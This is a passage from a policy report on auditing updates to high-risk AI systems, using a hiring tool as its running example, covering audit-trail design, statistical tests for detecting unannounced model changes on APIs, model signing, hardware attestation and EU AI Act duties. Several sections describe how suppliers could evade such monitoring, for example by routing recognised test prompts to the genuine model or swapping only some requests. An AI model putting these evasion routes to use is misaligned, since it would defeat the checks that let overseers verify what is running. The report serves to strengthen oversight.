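If an AI agent wrote the new instruction, the record has to name the agent, its version and a person who is accountable for the change. An investigator who finds one faulty change will need the agent's name and version to find everything else that version wrote. The record has to include a person because an agent cannot be disciplined, sued or questioned under oath.

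*AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda, 2025) proposes letting agents make some release decisions, such as withdrawing a faulty version. Its sample log entry records the agent's version, the underlying model, the version of the rules that limit the agent, the action it proposed, its confidence (0.92), its reasons and the outcome. The entry also records that no human overrode the decision, but it has no field for the human in charge.

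Baqar and colleagues let an agent earn more freedom in stages. At first it only makes recommendations, then it acts with a person's approval, and later it can act alone within limits, for example by withdrawing a version that serves up to 20% of traffic. Since nobody approves individual actions at that last stage, the accountable person is presumably whoever set the limits, so the log should link the version of the rules to the person who approved it.

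The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have tried to record both names. Their current guide, *AI Coding Assistants*, forbids AI agents to sign off on a change. A human has to review the code, sign it and take full responsibility for it. The developers used to require a tag with the agent's name and model version too. In July 2026, a proposal in Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* cut the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM" on the grounds that the names gave software companies free advertising and added little useful information. Corbet noted that at least one maintainer was already deleting the tags.

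Another developer, Jeff Layton, wanted to drop the requirement altogether. In a message quoted in Pinchart's reply on the kernel mailing list (2026), he argued that not everyone followed it and that nobody had made clear what the information was for. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reported that the developers had agreed by October to remove it. They still want authors to explain how they made a change, but in its cover letter rather than the changelog. *Corporate Linux* (LPAR, 2026), a blog post, objects that when serious defects appear, it will be hard to tell whether AI-generated code introduced them.

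The kernel's experience is a good reason not to rely on people to type such tags by hand, but a weaker reason not to record the agent at all in a high-risk system. A private log doesn't serve as advertising, the coding tool can enter its own version automatically, and the record has a clear purpose, which is to find related changes after a failure.

### Privacy and trade secrets

A log that nobody can alter is a bad place for personal data. Ojewale and colleagues suggest recording hashes and redacted summaries, with pointers to fuller logs under stricter access controls. They also warn against using the records to watch workers or users.

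But hashing alone does not hide much. Valsorda notes that someone with a list of hashed email addresses can hash likely addresses and look for matches. The hiring tool's scores would be far easier to guess. If an entry contains the hash of a whole-number score from 0 to 100, anyone can try all 101 possibilities in an instant.

Valsorda's solution is a "verifiable random function", which works like a hash with a private key. Only the operator can compute the value for a given email address, but anyone who receives the proof can check it. This also helps with deletion requests. The operator cannot remove the entry, but it can stop giving out the proof, and then only people who already saved the proof can link the entry to the address.

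Free text has a similar problem, because an engineer might put an applicant's name in the reason for an update. Keeping the text in an ordinary database and only its hash in the permanent log is safer, but the company must then preserve the text. Valsorda notes that outsiders cannot tell a lost original from one that the operator refuses to show. A regulator could reasonably treat a missing original as a refusal, since otherwise a company could hide a file by losing it.

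Providers may also object that a full record would reveal trade secrets. Ojewale and colleagues propose that a supplier publish a signed pointer to its own log, with a few harmless fields such as the model's version and hash. The hiring company could include the pointer in its trail, and an auditor could confirm that the two records match without reading the supplier's files.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a design for public agencies that use AI to assess grant applications. The model runs in a protected area of a processor, and the hardware signs a statement of what it loaded. An applicant's lawyer could compare that statement with the list of approved versions. This would confirm, without revealing the model, that the agency used the approved model, scoring rules and prompt, and that nobody altered the result afterwards.

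The method relies on trust in the chip's manufacturer, and it shows only that the approved prompt ran. The February instruction would have passed this check, since a manager had approved it. Someone has to read and test the instruction to judge whether it was fair to people with career breaks, so an outside reviewer will sometimes need confidential access to the originals.

### Causes, volume and false entries

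An audit trail can narrow the search for what caused a bad result, but it cannot show the cause. If a hiring tool began rejecting more women after three changes, an investigator can undo them one at a time and rerun the same applications. This is harder when changes interact, as they did in GPT-4o's training.

Volume is mostly a problem for the log of what the system did, since a hiring tool might score thousands of people a day but change only a few times a week. Storage and hashing are manageable even for this larger log. At Nakrani's speeds, a million events would take between 22 and 39 seconds of processor time. The proofs are also small. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes transparency logs for the actions of AI agents, cites a finding by Crosby and Wallach that a log of 80 million events needs only 3 kilobytes of proof. But there are too few people to read the entries. Ojewale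 and colleagues call for software that summarises entries and flags likely violations. A search for updates with no approval or no evaluation would be an easy place to start.

False entries are harder to deal with. Nakrani's guarantee assumes that the company recorded events honestly, so it does not cover entries that were false when written. Outside checkpoints help against one common kind, the backdated document. If a manager writes an approval in late March and dates it 11 February, the roots lodged in February will show that the log did not contain it then. They cannot show whether an approval written on the right day was sincere, or whether anyone ran the tests it mentions. To check the tests, a reviewer could ask for the raw results and repeat a sample.

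A missing entry leaves reviewers little to examine. Automatic logging reduces the number of entries people forget to make, and release software can refuse any update that has no record. The engineers who control that software may still be able to bypass it, as someone at xAI bypassed the company's review process in May 2025. An outsider who suspects this has to compare the log with the running system's behaviour.

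## Detecting changes that nobody recorded

An outsider can look for unlogged updates by questioning the running system and comparing its answers with earlier ones, which is inexpensive and needs no help from the provider. The alternative, a hardware-signed proof of which files are running, is much more precise, but only the provider can supply it.

### From changed answers to a statistical test

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, partly because it had become less responsive to prompts asking it to reason step by step. GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task.

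Many people concluded that GPT-4 had got worse. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of the paper, objects that a model can have an ability without showing it in response to a particular prompt. The distinction makes little difference to a rejected job applicant, since the tool's behaviour affected her either way. It matters more for the remedy, because a better prompt might restore a behaviour but probably not a lost ability.

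Chen and colleagues compared two versions that everyone knew were different. To detect an unannounced change, an auditor can use a two-sample test to distinguish it from the ordinary variation between runs. In an invented example, an auditor sends a model the same short prompt four times in February and four times in March, and records the probability that the model gives to "Yes" as its first word.

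| Month | Four readings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| February | 60.1%, 60.4%, 59.8%, 60.3% | 60.15% |
| March | 57.2%, 57.5%, 56.9%, 57.4% | 57.25% |

1. The auditor calculates the difference between the averages, which is 2.9 points.
2. The auditor pools the eight readings and splits them into two groups of four in every possible way. There are 70 ways.
3. Only two of the 70 splits give a difference of 2.9 points or more: the real one, and the same one with the months swapped.
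4. If nothing had changed, a gap this large would therefore appear about 3% of the time (2 in 70).

An auditor who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm would report a change, but one who accepts only 1% would not. With eight readings in total, the p-value can't fall below about 3%. With ten readings a month, there are 184,756 ways to split the readings into two groups of ten, and the p-value can fall to about 0.001%.

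Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied this reasoning to whole answers. Their test compares two groups of answers by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token. If answers match better within each group than between the groups, the groups probably came from different models or settings. In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected compressed and watermarked models a median of 77% of the time, at a 5% false alarm rate. It was much weaker at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit weights.

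In summer 2024, researchers tested 31 endpoints, each one company's service for one model. Nine companies ran the endpoints, which all served Llama models, whose weights Meta publishes. Eleven endpoints (35%) gave answers that differed from those of the published weights. The false alarm rate was set at 1%, so chance alone would produce fewer than one such result on average. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

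Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Its answers seemed less varied than the original's, which could be due to different decoding settings rather than a swapped model. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the companies whose endpoints all passed, and states that Together did not see the results before publication.

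Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic has the weights of their main models, so an auditor has to use the service's earlier answers as the reference. Comparing later answers with these can show that something has changed, but not that the first version was the approved one. To confirm that, a regulator would need to collect the reference answers when it assesses the system.

### Watching a service every hour

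*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the whole prompt is the letter "x". The auditor asks for one token in reply, along with the log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens). These vary slightly between identical requests, partly because of other traffic on the server, so the test compares averages, as in the example above.

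A one-letter prompt is enough because fine-tuning and compression usually alter all of a model's weights, which shifts the output probabilities for almost any prompt. In the laboratory, the test could detect a single step of fine-tuning on a single example. It was less sensitive to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses less computation and changes the model much less.

The researchers then checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. An hourly test with a 5% false alarm rate would give 438 false alarms a year at an endpoint that never changed. They therefore counted a change only if the difference was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights.

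The strict threshold should have kept false alarms rare, but nobody knows how rare. When the researchers asked about some earlier alarms, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. A reviewer with access to the companies' update logs could have checked each alarm against that day's entries and asked about any alarm without a matching entry.

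Providers can also make the test harder to run. Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, returned log-probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

A later method needs only the text of the model's replies. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts for which two words are almost equally likely to begin the reply. At temperature zero a model should always choose the likelier word, but when two are nearly tied, tiny numerical differences between runs can change which one it chooses. Even a small change to the weights tends to break the tie, and the model then gives the same word every time. To find such prompts, the auditor sends random prompts three times each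 and keeps those that get different replies. This worked on 78% of 131 endpoints.

Each check uses five of these prompts, three times each. If a prompt is still evenly tied, all three replies will match one time in four. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 1,024. An auditor who raised the alarm only when the replies matched on all five would get a false alarm about every three years with daily checks, or every six weeks with hourly checks. This rule would miss an update that broke only some of the ties, so the researchers' own score averages the differences across prompts.

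Researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. This is good evidence that the monitoring method works on live services, although the confirmed change was one the company had recorded.

### Swapping only some of the requests

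A supplier can save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers of well-known models, found signs that some of them had substituted other models. Partial swaps are much harder to detect. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues replaced one answer in five with an answer from a compressed version of the same model, and the test from Gao and colleagues detected the change no better than chance.

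Cai and colleagues also point out that a dishonest supplier could recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model. An hourly request consisting of the letter "x" would be easy to spot. Prompts that look like ordinary traffic are harder to recognise but cost more.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test designed to detect partial swaps. The auditor runs each returned answer through a trusted copy of the advertised model to measure how unlikely that model was to produce it. Legitimate differences in settings tend to shift all the measurements together, so the method first corrects for a shared shift. It then counts the answers that are still very unlikely. If there are more than legitimate settings would produce, the auditor reports a swap.

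In 13 of 16 trials with 200 requests, the test detected a swap of 10% of the requests at least 69% of the time. But in a trial with ordinary user settings, it completely missed a 10% swap to the previous release of the same model, even with 400 requests, which is worrying for anyone checking updates. The test also needs the model's weights, so an outsider could not use it on GPT or Claude.

| Test | One check | API cost | Smallest change detected | False alarms |
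|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues: whole answers | About 250 answers | Under $1 per audit | 42 steps of fine-tuning, more than half the time | Set at 1% for live services |
| Chauvin and colleagues: log-probabilities | 20 one-token replies | $0.14 a year, hourly | One step of fine-tuning | Unknown on live services |
| Chauvin and colleagues: tied words | 15 one-token replies | $2.20 a year, hourly | One step of fine-tuning, less reliably | Unknown on live services |
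| *API-TAIL*: surprising answers | 200 answers | Under $0.16 per audit | 5% of requests swapped, for some substitutes | At most 6.9% at 26 honest endpoints |

What counts as a false alarm depends on which changes a reviewer wants to detect. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a test that is meant to flag a different model but ignore new settings on the same one. It flagged a different model 78% of the time and a slight change in temperature 8% of the time, but it also flagged a large change in reasoning effort 61% of the time. That would be a mistake to someone looking for a swapped model, but someone checking an update log would want the alarm, because a change in reasoning effort is an update.

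### Testing the hiring tool itself

Running these tests on the supplier's model would not have revealed the February instruction in the hiring example, because the company that makes the tool adds its instructions to each request. A reviewer has to test the finished tool, for instance by submitting the same invented applications every week. If some of the invented applicants had career breaks, their scores would probably have dropped after 11 February. General prompts work well for detecting changes that affect the whole model, but they may miss a new rule for one group of people unless the tests include that group.

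Randomness is easier to handle if the provider cooperates. The software's random choice of words depends on a starting value called a seed. *DiFR* (2025) proposes checking outputs against a trusted copy of the model that uses the same seed, which removes most of the random variation. If a hiring company logged the seed for each score, a disputed application would be much easier to rerun.

### Signed model files

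Reviewers with inside access can start by checking the model's files. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a tool for signing models of any size and checking the signatures. The publisher signs a list of the files' hashes, and anyone who downloads the model can check its files against that list. This check would reveal even an edit too small for any of the behavioural tests to detect.

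A model's signature protects a user only if someone checks it. The chipmaker NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), checking the signature when a server downloads a model is still a manual step.

The file that people run can also differ from the one the developer signed. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of compressed models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Often, someone other than the original developer compresses the model. That person can sign the result, but the signature shows only who published it, not that it was made faithfully from the original. To check that, an outsider would have to repeat the compression and get an identical file. None of the 198 collections recorded enough information to do so, partly because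 the file format has no field for the software environment.

For four collections, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the main compressed files from the published details. They reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit after adding a compiler setting and, for some models, the exact compression recipe for each part. This is fairly little information, and a hiring company that runs a compressed model could record it when making the file.

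### Proof from the hardware

A signed file on a disk may not be the file that answers requests. Hardware attestation, which *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes, addresses this with the protected area of a processor mentioned in the previous section:

1. The reviewer sends a fresh random number, so that the provider cannot reuse an old reply.
2. The processor hashes the software it loaded into the protected area and signs that hash together with the random number.
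3. The reviewer checks the signature against the chipmaker's keys and compares the hash with the approved one.
4. The signed statement also includes the key for the connection, which shows that the reviewer is talking to that protected area and not to another server.

*Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a design in which the weights can stay secret. The server software is open source, so outsiders can confirm that it hashes the weights correctly and puts the hash in the signed statement. A separate program, also in a protected area, tests the same weights and certifies their score. A customer can then confirm that the model in use is the one that received that score. Of the methods here, this comes closest to proving that the served model is the one on record.

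The slowdown seems manageable. When Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one NVIDIA chip with 64 requests at a time, protection reduced its total output by about 3%. The wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds. A purely mathematical proof would not need special hardware, but in 2025 one such method took several minutes to produce a proof for a medium-sized model.

Apple already uses attestation on a large scale in Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the user's device encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested software matches an entry in a public transparency log can read it. This check happens before every request, so it can prevent an unrecorded software change from reaching users, whereas the behavioural tests can only detect one afterwards.

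Apple promises to publish each version of the software within 90 days of logging it, so outsiders may not be able to inspect a version until it has been in use for weeks. The system's servers also delete each request after answering it and have no general-purpose log, which protects privacy but would hamper an investigation. An employer that used such a service to score applicants would have to keep the applications and scores itself.

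Attestation covers only what is inside the protected area. If the hiring tool looks up guidelines in an outside database, someone can rewrite them without changing the hash. Attestation would also fail to detect a faulty router sending requests to the wrong servers, as happened with Claude in August 2025, because each server attests only to its own software.

In Apple's original system, a reviewer has to trust Apple as the chipmaker, and Apple also writes the software and runs the servers. An outside observer monitors the checks on new hardware, but the reviewer still has to trust Apple for most of the rest. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some of the work would move to Google's data centres. According to InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026), the new servers rely on security hardware from NVIDIA, Intel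 and Google. Apple therefore no longer makes all the hardware used to verify its software, but Google supplies some of that hardware and also runs the data centres that house it.

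## The EU AI Act: event logs, substantial modification and outside assessment

An outsider who notices that a system has changed still needs the provider's records to learn what the change was and who approved it. For high-risk systems in the EU, the AI Act requires automatic logs of what the system does and, separately, documents describing how it has changed. For hiring tools and most other uses on its high-risk list, the Act lets the provider judge whether these records are adequate.

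These duties do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The amendment did not change the wording on logs and substantial modification, but it changed some of the rules on suppliers, monitoring and outside assessment.

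### What the logs contain and how long they last

Article 12 requires every high-risk system to allow "the automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a copy of the text with its new dates, the system must be able to record events that help with:

- identifying situations that could make the system a risk or lead to a substantial modification
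- the provider's monitoring after release
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in use

The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, which reference database the system searched, which input led to a match and who checked the result. They don't have to include the software version. The article has no such list for hiring tools, so the provider chooses what to log.

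Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer each to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose. The minimum is six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. If a hiring tool runs on its provider's servers, the employer deploying it may not control any logs.

The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for a dispute about a job. The applicant in the running example scored 57 on 9 March, so a company that kept its logs only that long could delete hers in September. If she complained in October, an investigator might find full documentation of the February instruction but nothing to connect it with her rejection.

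Some engineers read Article 12 broadly. *Record-Keeping*, aai-institute's guide for developers, counts experiment tracking and data versioning as ways to meet it, along with a run number that lets someone reconstruct how a model was made. A provider that did all this would record much of its change history. But Article 12 does not mention reasons or approvals, and a provider could plausibly argue that a time-stamped list of inputs, outputs and errors is enough.

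*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* also argues that the usual logs are insufficient, even when they include model versions and tool calls, because many serious failures come from how people work with the system, such as when it is unclear who should step in. A log for the hiring tool would show a score and a rejection, but it might not show whether a recruiter ever opened the application.

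### Where the history of changes belongs

The history of changes belongs in the technical documentation, which the provider writes before release and must then keep up to date. Annex IV lists its contents, which include:

- the system's version and how it relates to earlier versions
- the versions of relevant software, and any requirements for updating it
- any changes fixed in advance, and how the system will stay compliant after them
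- test reports, which the people responsible must date and sign
- a description of "relevant changes made by the provider" during the system's life

Article 17 also requires a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and maintaining the AI system. These must cover how the provider manages modifications and which managers and staff are responsible for what. The provider must keep the technical documentation and the quality management documents for ten years after the AI system goes on the market.

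Annex IV still falls well short of the minimum record for one update set out in the section on audit-trail design. It covers versions and tests, but it does not require the reason for each change, the name of the person who approved it, a way to reverse it, or tamper-evident storage. A careless provider could sum up half a year of edits to its instructions in one sentence. Providers could write the missing requirements into their Article 17 procedures, and an auditor could then check whether staff follow them.

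Read literally, changes "made by the provider" do not include changes by suppliers, such as a new model, although the duty to keep the documentation current should cover them. The amendment helps a little by expressly including suppliers of AI models in Article 25. They must agree in writing with the provider of a high-risk system on the information and technical access the provider needs, and authorities can fine companies that fail to do this.

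But the agreement does not have to include notice of updates. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, finds almost nothing in the Act about how companies in the supply chain should tell each other about modifications. A hiring company that wants two months to test a new model before it goes live will have to negotiate for that time.

### When a change is substantial

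Most changes need only an entry in the documentation. A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines the term, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the definition survived the amendment unchanged. It works as a series of questions about a change after release:

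1. Did the provider foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment? If so, it is not substantial.
2. If not, does it affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems? These cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. If it does, it is substantial.
3. If compliance is unaffected, does the change modify the purpose that the provider assessed? If it does, it is also substantial.

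The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, technical documentation and sales material. A provider that starts advertising its recruitment tool for deciding staff promotions could therefore widen the intended purpose without changing the software.

Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if the system stays with the same customer. If another organisation makes the modification, it becomes the provider and takes over the provider's duties. Since the amendment, the original provider's duty to help the new one expressly includes sharing enough technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing.

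The new assessment may be less work than it sounds. Schnurr cites the Commission's Blue Guide, its general guidance on EU product rules, under which a company does not have to repeat tests or rewrite documents for anything the modification did not affect.

Article 43(4) also makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system are not substantial if the provider decided on them at the time of the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The provider must also describe them to deployers in the instructions for use. For other systems, the definition of substantial modification has much the same effect, because it excludes any change the provider planned.

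For the hiring tool, an entry of this kind might commit the maker to retraining the model every three months on the previous twelve months of applications. A new version could go live only if accuracy on a fixed test set fell by less than one point and no group's pass rate fell by more than two points. Nobody outside the company has to approve such a plan for a hiring tool, although US regulators approve similar plans for medical devices (see the next section).

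Providers therefore have a reason to plan broadly. Schnurr observes that the scope of the initial assessment is a strategic choice, because it determines how much reassessment will be necessary later. However, changes have to stay within what the original risk assessment covered. A statement such as "We may improve the model from time to time" should not qualify as a plan, because nobody could use it to tell whether a later change was planned.

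### Sorting four changes to a hiring tool

Schnurr analyzes a tool that a retailer buys to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The table uses similar reasoning for the tool in the running example.

| Change | Likely answer | What could alter it |
|---|---|---|
| The maker patches a software library | Maintenance, so not substantial | The patch changes how the tool reads CVs |
| The employer raises the pass mark from 60 to 65 | Not substantial if the assessment covered that range; otherwise unclear | Pass rates fall much further for one group |
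| The maker retrains the model on new applications | Not substantial if the maker planned it and the results stay within set limits | New kinds of data, or results outside the limits |
| The employer uses the tool to decide promotions | Substantial | The original assessment already covered promotions |

The Blue Guide allows companies to treat software updates and repairs as maintenance as long as the changes do not affect compliance, but they can't be sure of that without a test. Punzi and colleagues describe how recruitment tools first extract information from CVs, which is difficult because layouts vary so much. Suppose a patched library starts to skip the second column of two-column CVs. The tool would miss half of some applicants' experience and become less accurate, although nobody had changed the model. Running the same few hundred CVs through the tool before and after each patch would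 reveal the problem with little effort.

The pass mark is harder to classify. In Schnurr's version, the employer adjusts it through a settings page that the maker provides, and the risks may shift even though no code or training data has changed. In a hypothetical case, a pass mark of 60 might let through 50% of applicants without a career break and 46% of those with one. Raising it to 65 might cut those figures to 36% and 21%, widening the gap from 4 percentage points to 15.

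If changing the pass mark is a substantial modification, the employer who changes it becomes the provider. This would be a heavy consequence for changing one setting. The maker can prevent it by testing a range of pass marks, stating that range in the instructions and blocking any pass mark outside it.

Schnurr notes that routine retraining on the same kind of data can also shift results between groups. The risk is greater if recruiters have been following the tool's scores, because the new data then contain its earlier mistakes. Article 15 requires providers to reduce such feedback loops as far as possible in systems that continue to learn. A retraining plan should therefore specify where the new examples come from and what results each version must reach.

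Promotion is the clearest case because Annex III lists it separately from recruitment. In Schnurr's example, the retailer also feeds the model performance reviews and attendance data, which the maker never tested it on, and adds analysis of candidates' videos. The case is less clear if the retailer still uses the tool only for outside applicants but extends it from entry-level jobs to every job it advertises. The listed use is the same, but the tool now affects applicants for jobs its maker may never have considered.

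The instruction of 11 February, which told the model to give less weight to old experience, is also hard to classify. Schnurr lists revised system instructions, new safety filters and new human oversight arrangements among the changes that can affect compliance. If the maker had not planned this change, whether it counts as a substantial modification depends on its effect, and the maker's test could not show the effect on people with career breaks. A provider that tests too little can honestly report that it found no effect on compliance.

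A supplier's new model raises the same question on a larger scale, since it can change the tool's accuracy considerably. Suppliers retire old models, so the maker knows from the start that it will have to replace the one it uses. It would be sensible to cover the replacement in the initial assessment and include the tests a new model has to pass.

A provider may also want to test a new version on some real applicants first, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o's users. Schnurr explains that this could count either as development or as deployment of a modified system. The Act exempts most development before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 separately permits such testing for high-risk systems, but requires a test plan, registration and the participants' informed consent.

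### Monitoring after release

A hiring tool can stop meeting the requirements even if no one modifies it, because the pool of applicants changes. Article 72 therefore requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life and to check that the system still complies. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems.

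The provider sets out its method in a monitoring plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. Under the original Act, the Commission would have imposed a common template for this plan. The European Union removed that power in 2026 to give providers more flexibility. The Commission now has to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for hiring tools begin. Without a common format, authorities will find it harder to compare monitoring across companies.

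Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. Serious incidents include deaths, injuries and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a discriminatory update to a hiring tool could qualify. The provider must also inform the authorities before it investigates by altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. In July 2025, the Grok team found its faulty instructions by removing parts of them and watching what happened. If Grok had been a high-risk system and the failure a serious incident, the team would have had to tell the authorities before it began.

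### Who checks from outside

Annex III covers eight areas of high-risk use. For seven of them, including employment, Article 43 prescribes "internal control", which means the provider assesses its own system without an outside inspection. The provider checks its quality management system against Article 17 and its technical documentation against the Act's requirements. It also confirms that its design process and monitoring match the documentation, then declares that the system complies.

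The procedure is the same after a substantial modification. Schnurr expects notified bodies, the independent organisations that EU states designate to assess products, to play a key role in reassessing modified systems, but they can do so only where the procedure already involves them. They have no role for hiring tools, whose makers decide whether a change was substantial and, if so, carry out the new assessment themselves.

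Biometric systems are the only Annex III systems that may need assessment by a notified body. A provider that has fully applied the relevant official standards may choose internal control instead. According to VDE, a German technology association, a notified body is compulsory when no such standards or equivalent specifications are available. The amendment introduced a list of codes that define what each notified body may assess. For Annex III uses, the list has codes for three kinds of biometric system and none for hiring, so the maker of a hiring tool could not get a notified body's certificate under the Act, though it could still hire a private auditor.

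When a notified body takes part under Annex VII, the provider must tell it about any intended change that could affect the system's compliance or purpose. The notified body, rather than the provider that would bear the cost, then decides whether the change needs a new conformity assessment or only a supplement to the existing certificate.

Under the European Commission's *Annex 7*, the notified body also has access to the premises where the provider designs, develops and tests the system, and it carries out periodic audits, during which it may run further tests. The annex does not specify how often these audits must happen. But under Article 44, a certificate lasts at most four years for an Annex III system and five for an Annex I product, so the system eventually comes up for reassessment even if nothing appears to have changed.

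For AI in products, the assessment follows the law on that product. In 2026 the European Union extended Annex VII's periodic audits to these systems, but not its rule that providers must report changes, so any such duty has to come from the product law. If the product law lets a manufacturer apply official standards instead of being assessed by a notified body, the manufacturer keeps that option when it adds high-risk AI, provided it also applies standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

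Public authorities can examine any high-risk system. If they make a reasoned request, the provider must hand over its documentation and the logs it controls. The authorities can also see the training and test data and, as a last resort, the source code. But the Act sets no schedule for reviewing hiring tools, so a review would probably start with a complaint, an incident or an authority's own suspicion.

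An equality body investigating the March rejection would have to request the documents required by the Act from the market surveillance authority, the Act's national regulator. The authority must obtain them from the company if necessary. Before the amendment, the equality body could have asked the company directly. It keeps any powers it has under other laws.

If the same company makes both the hiring tool and the general-purpose model behind it, the supervisor is the European Commission's AI Office. The amendment allows the office to inspect premises, order a company to preserve data and documents, and appoint independent auditors. It can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate. An order to preserve documents could help in a dispute about an update if the company receives it before deleting the logs.

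### Standards and guidelines

At the Commission's request, European standards bodies write standards that are supposed to turn the Act's general requirements into detailed ones. Once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities presume the provider meets the requirements the standard covers.

The standards are behind schedule. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, records missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, while the others were still in development. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, describes the October 2025 draft, prEN 18286, as translating Article 17 into controls that a company can implement and audit. CMS adds that a published standard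 carries the presumption of conformity only once it is listed in the Official Journal.

The European standard on logging will take longer. The draft, prEN 18229-1, also covers transparency and human oversight, and was among those unfinished in October. ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging by AI systems internationally, but an international standard gives no presumption of conformity under the Act unless the European standards bodies adopt it and the EU lists it. Meanwhile, a biometric provider cannot use the quality management standard to avoid assessment by a notified body, because that standard does not cover the technical requirements for the system itself.

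The Commission's guidelines are also late. Duball (2026) reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that a first draft appeared on 19 May 2026, after a February deadline. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) is not binding and covers only which systems count as high-risk. According to the draft, further guidelines will cover the requirements and duties.

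The Act also requires the Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification, but sets no date for them. In June 2026, Schnurr described them as forthcoming. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has tried to fill part of the gap with its *Conformity assessment guideline*, a non-binding introduction for use until the standards are available.

### Vagueness, burden and small changes that add up

Critics object that nobody can tell in advance when a routine update becomes a substantial modification, because the definition depends on whether compliance "is affected" but does not specify by how much. Schnurr proposes that the Commission publish general criteria and lists of changes that do and do not usually qualify, with numerical thresholds where feasible. Existing EU guidance on medical software includes such examples and a flowchart, and draft guidance on cybersecurity works through software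 updates in a similar way.

Lists would help engineers, who have to make these decisions quickly. But a list that classed short edits to instructions as safe would have let the February instruction through. The lists would work better with a condition, for example that an edit is routine only if a test covering the affected groups shows no significant shift. Schnurr also warns that rigid criteria could soon be out of date.

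The European Union supported the objection about burden in its reasons for the amendment, acknowledging that compliance had proved more burdensome than expected. It blamed late standards and late preparations by national governments. It gave providers of Annex III systems 16 more months to comply, and it let somewhat larger companies use the simplified documentation that the original Act allowed for small and medium-sized ones. Schnurr worries that a broad reading of "substantial" would discourage companies from improving their systems, and recommends that routine changes normally not count as substantial. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow reading, are among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series, though the paper states that they are not responsible for its contents.

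The worry is more convincing for systems that need a notified body, because the provider must pay an outsider and wait for the result at each reassessment. For a hiring tool, the provider's own staff do the new assessment, and they check largely what the change affected. Much of that work is testing that a responsible company would do anyway.

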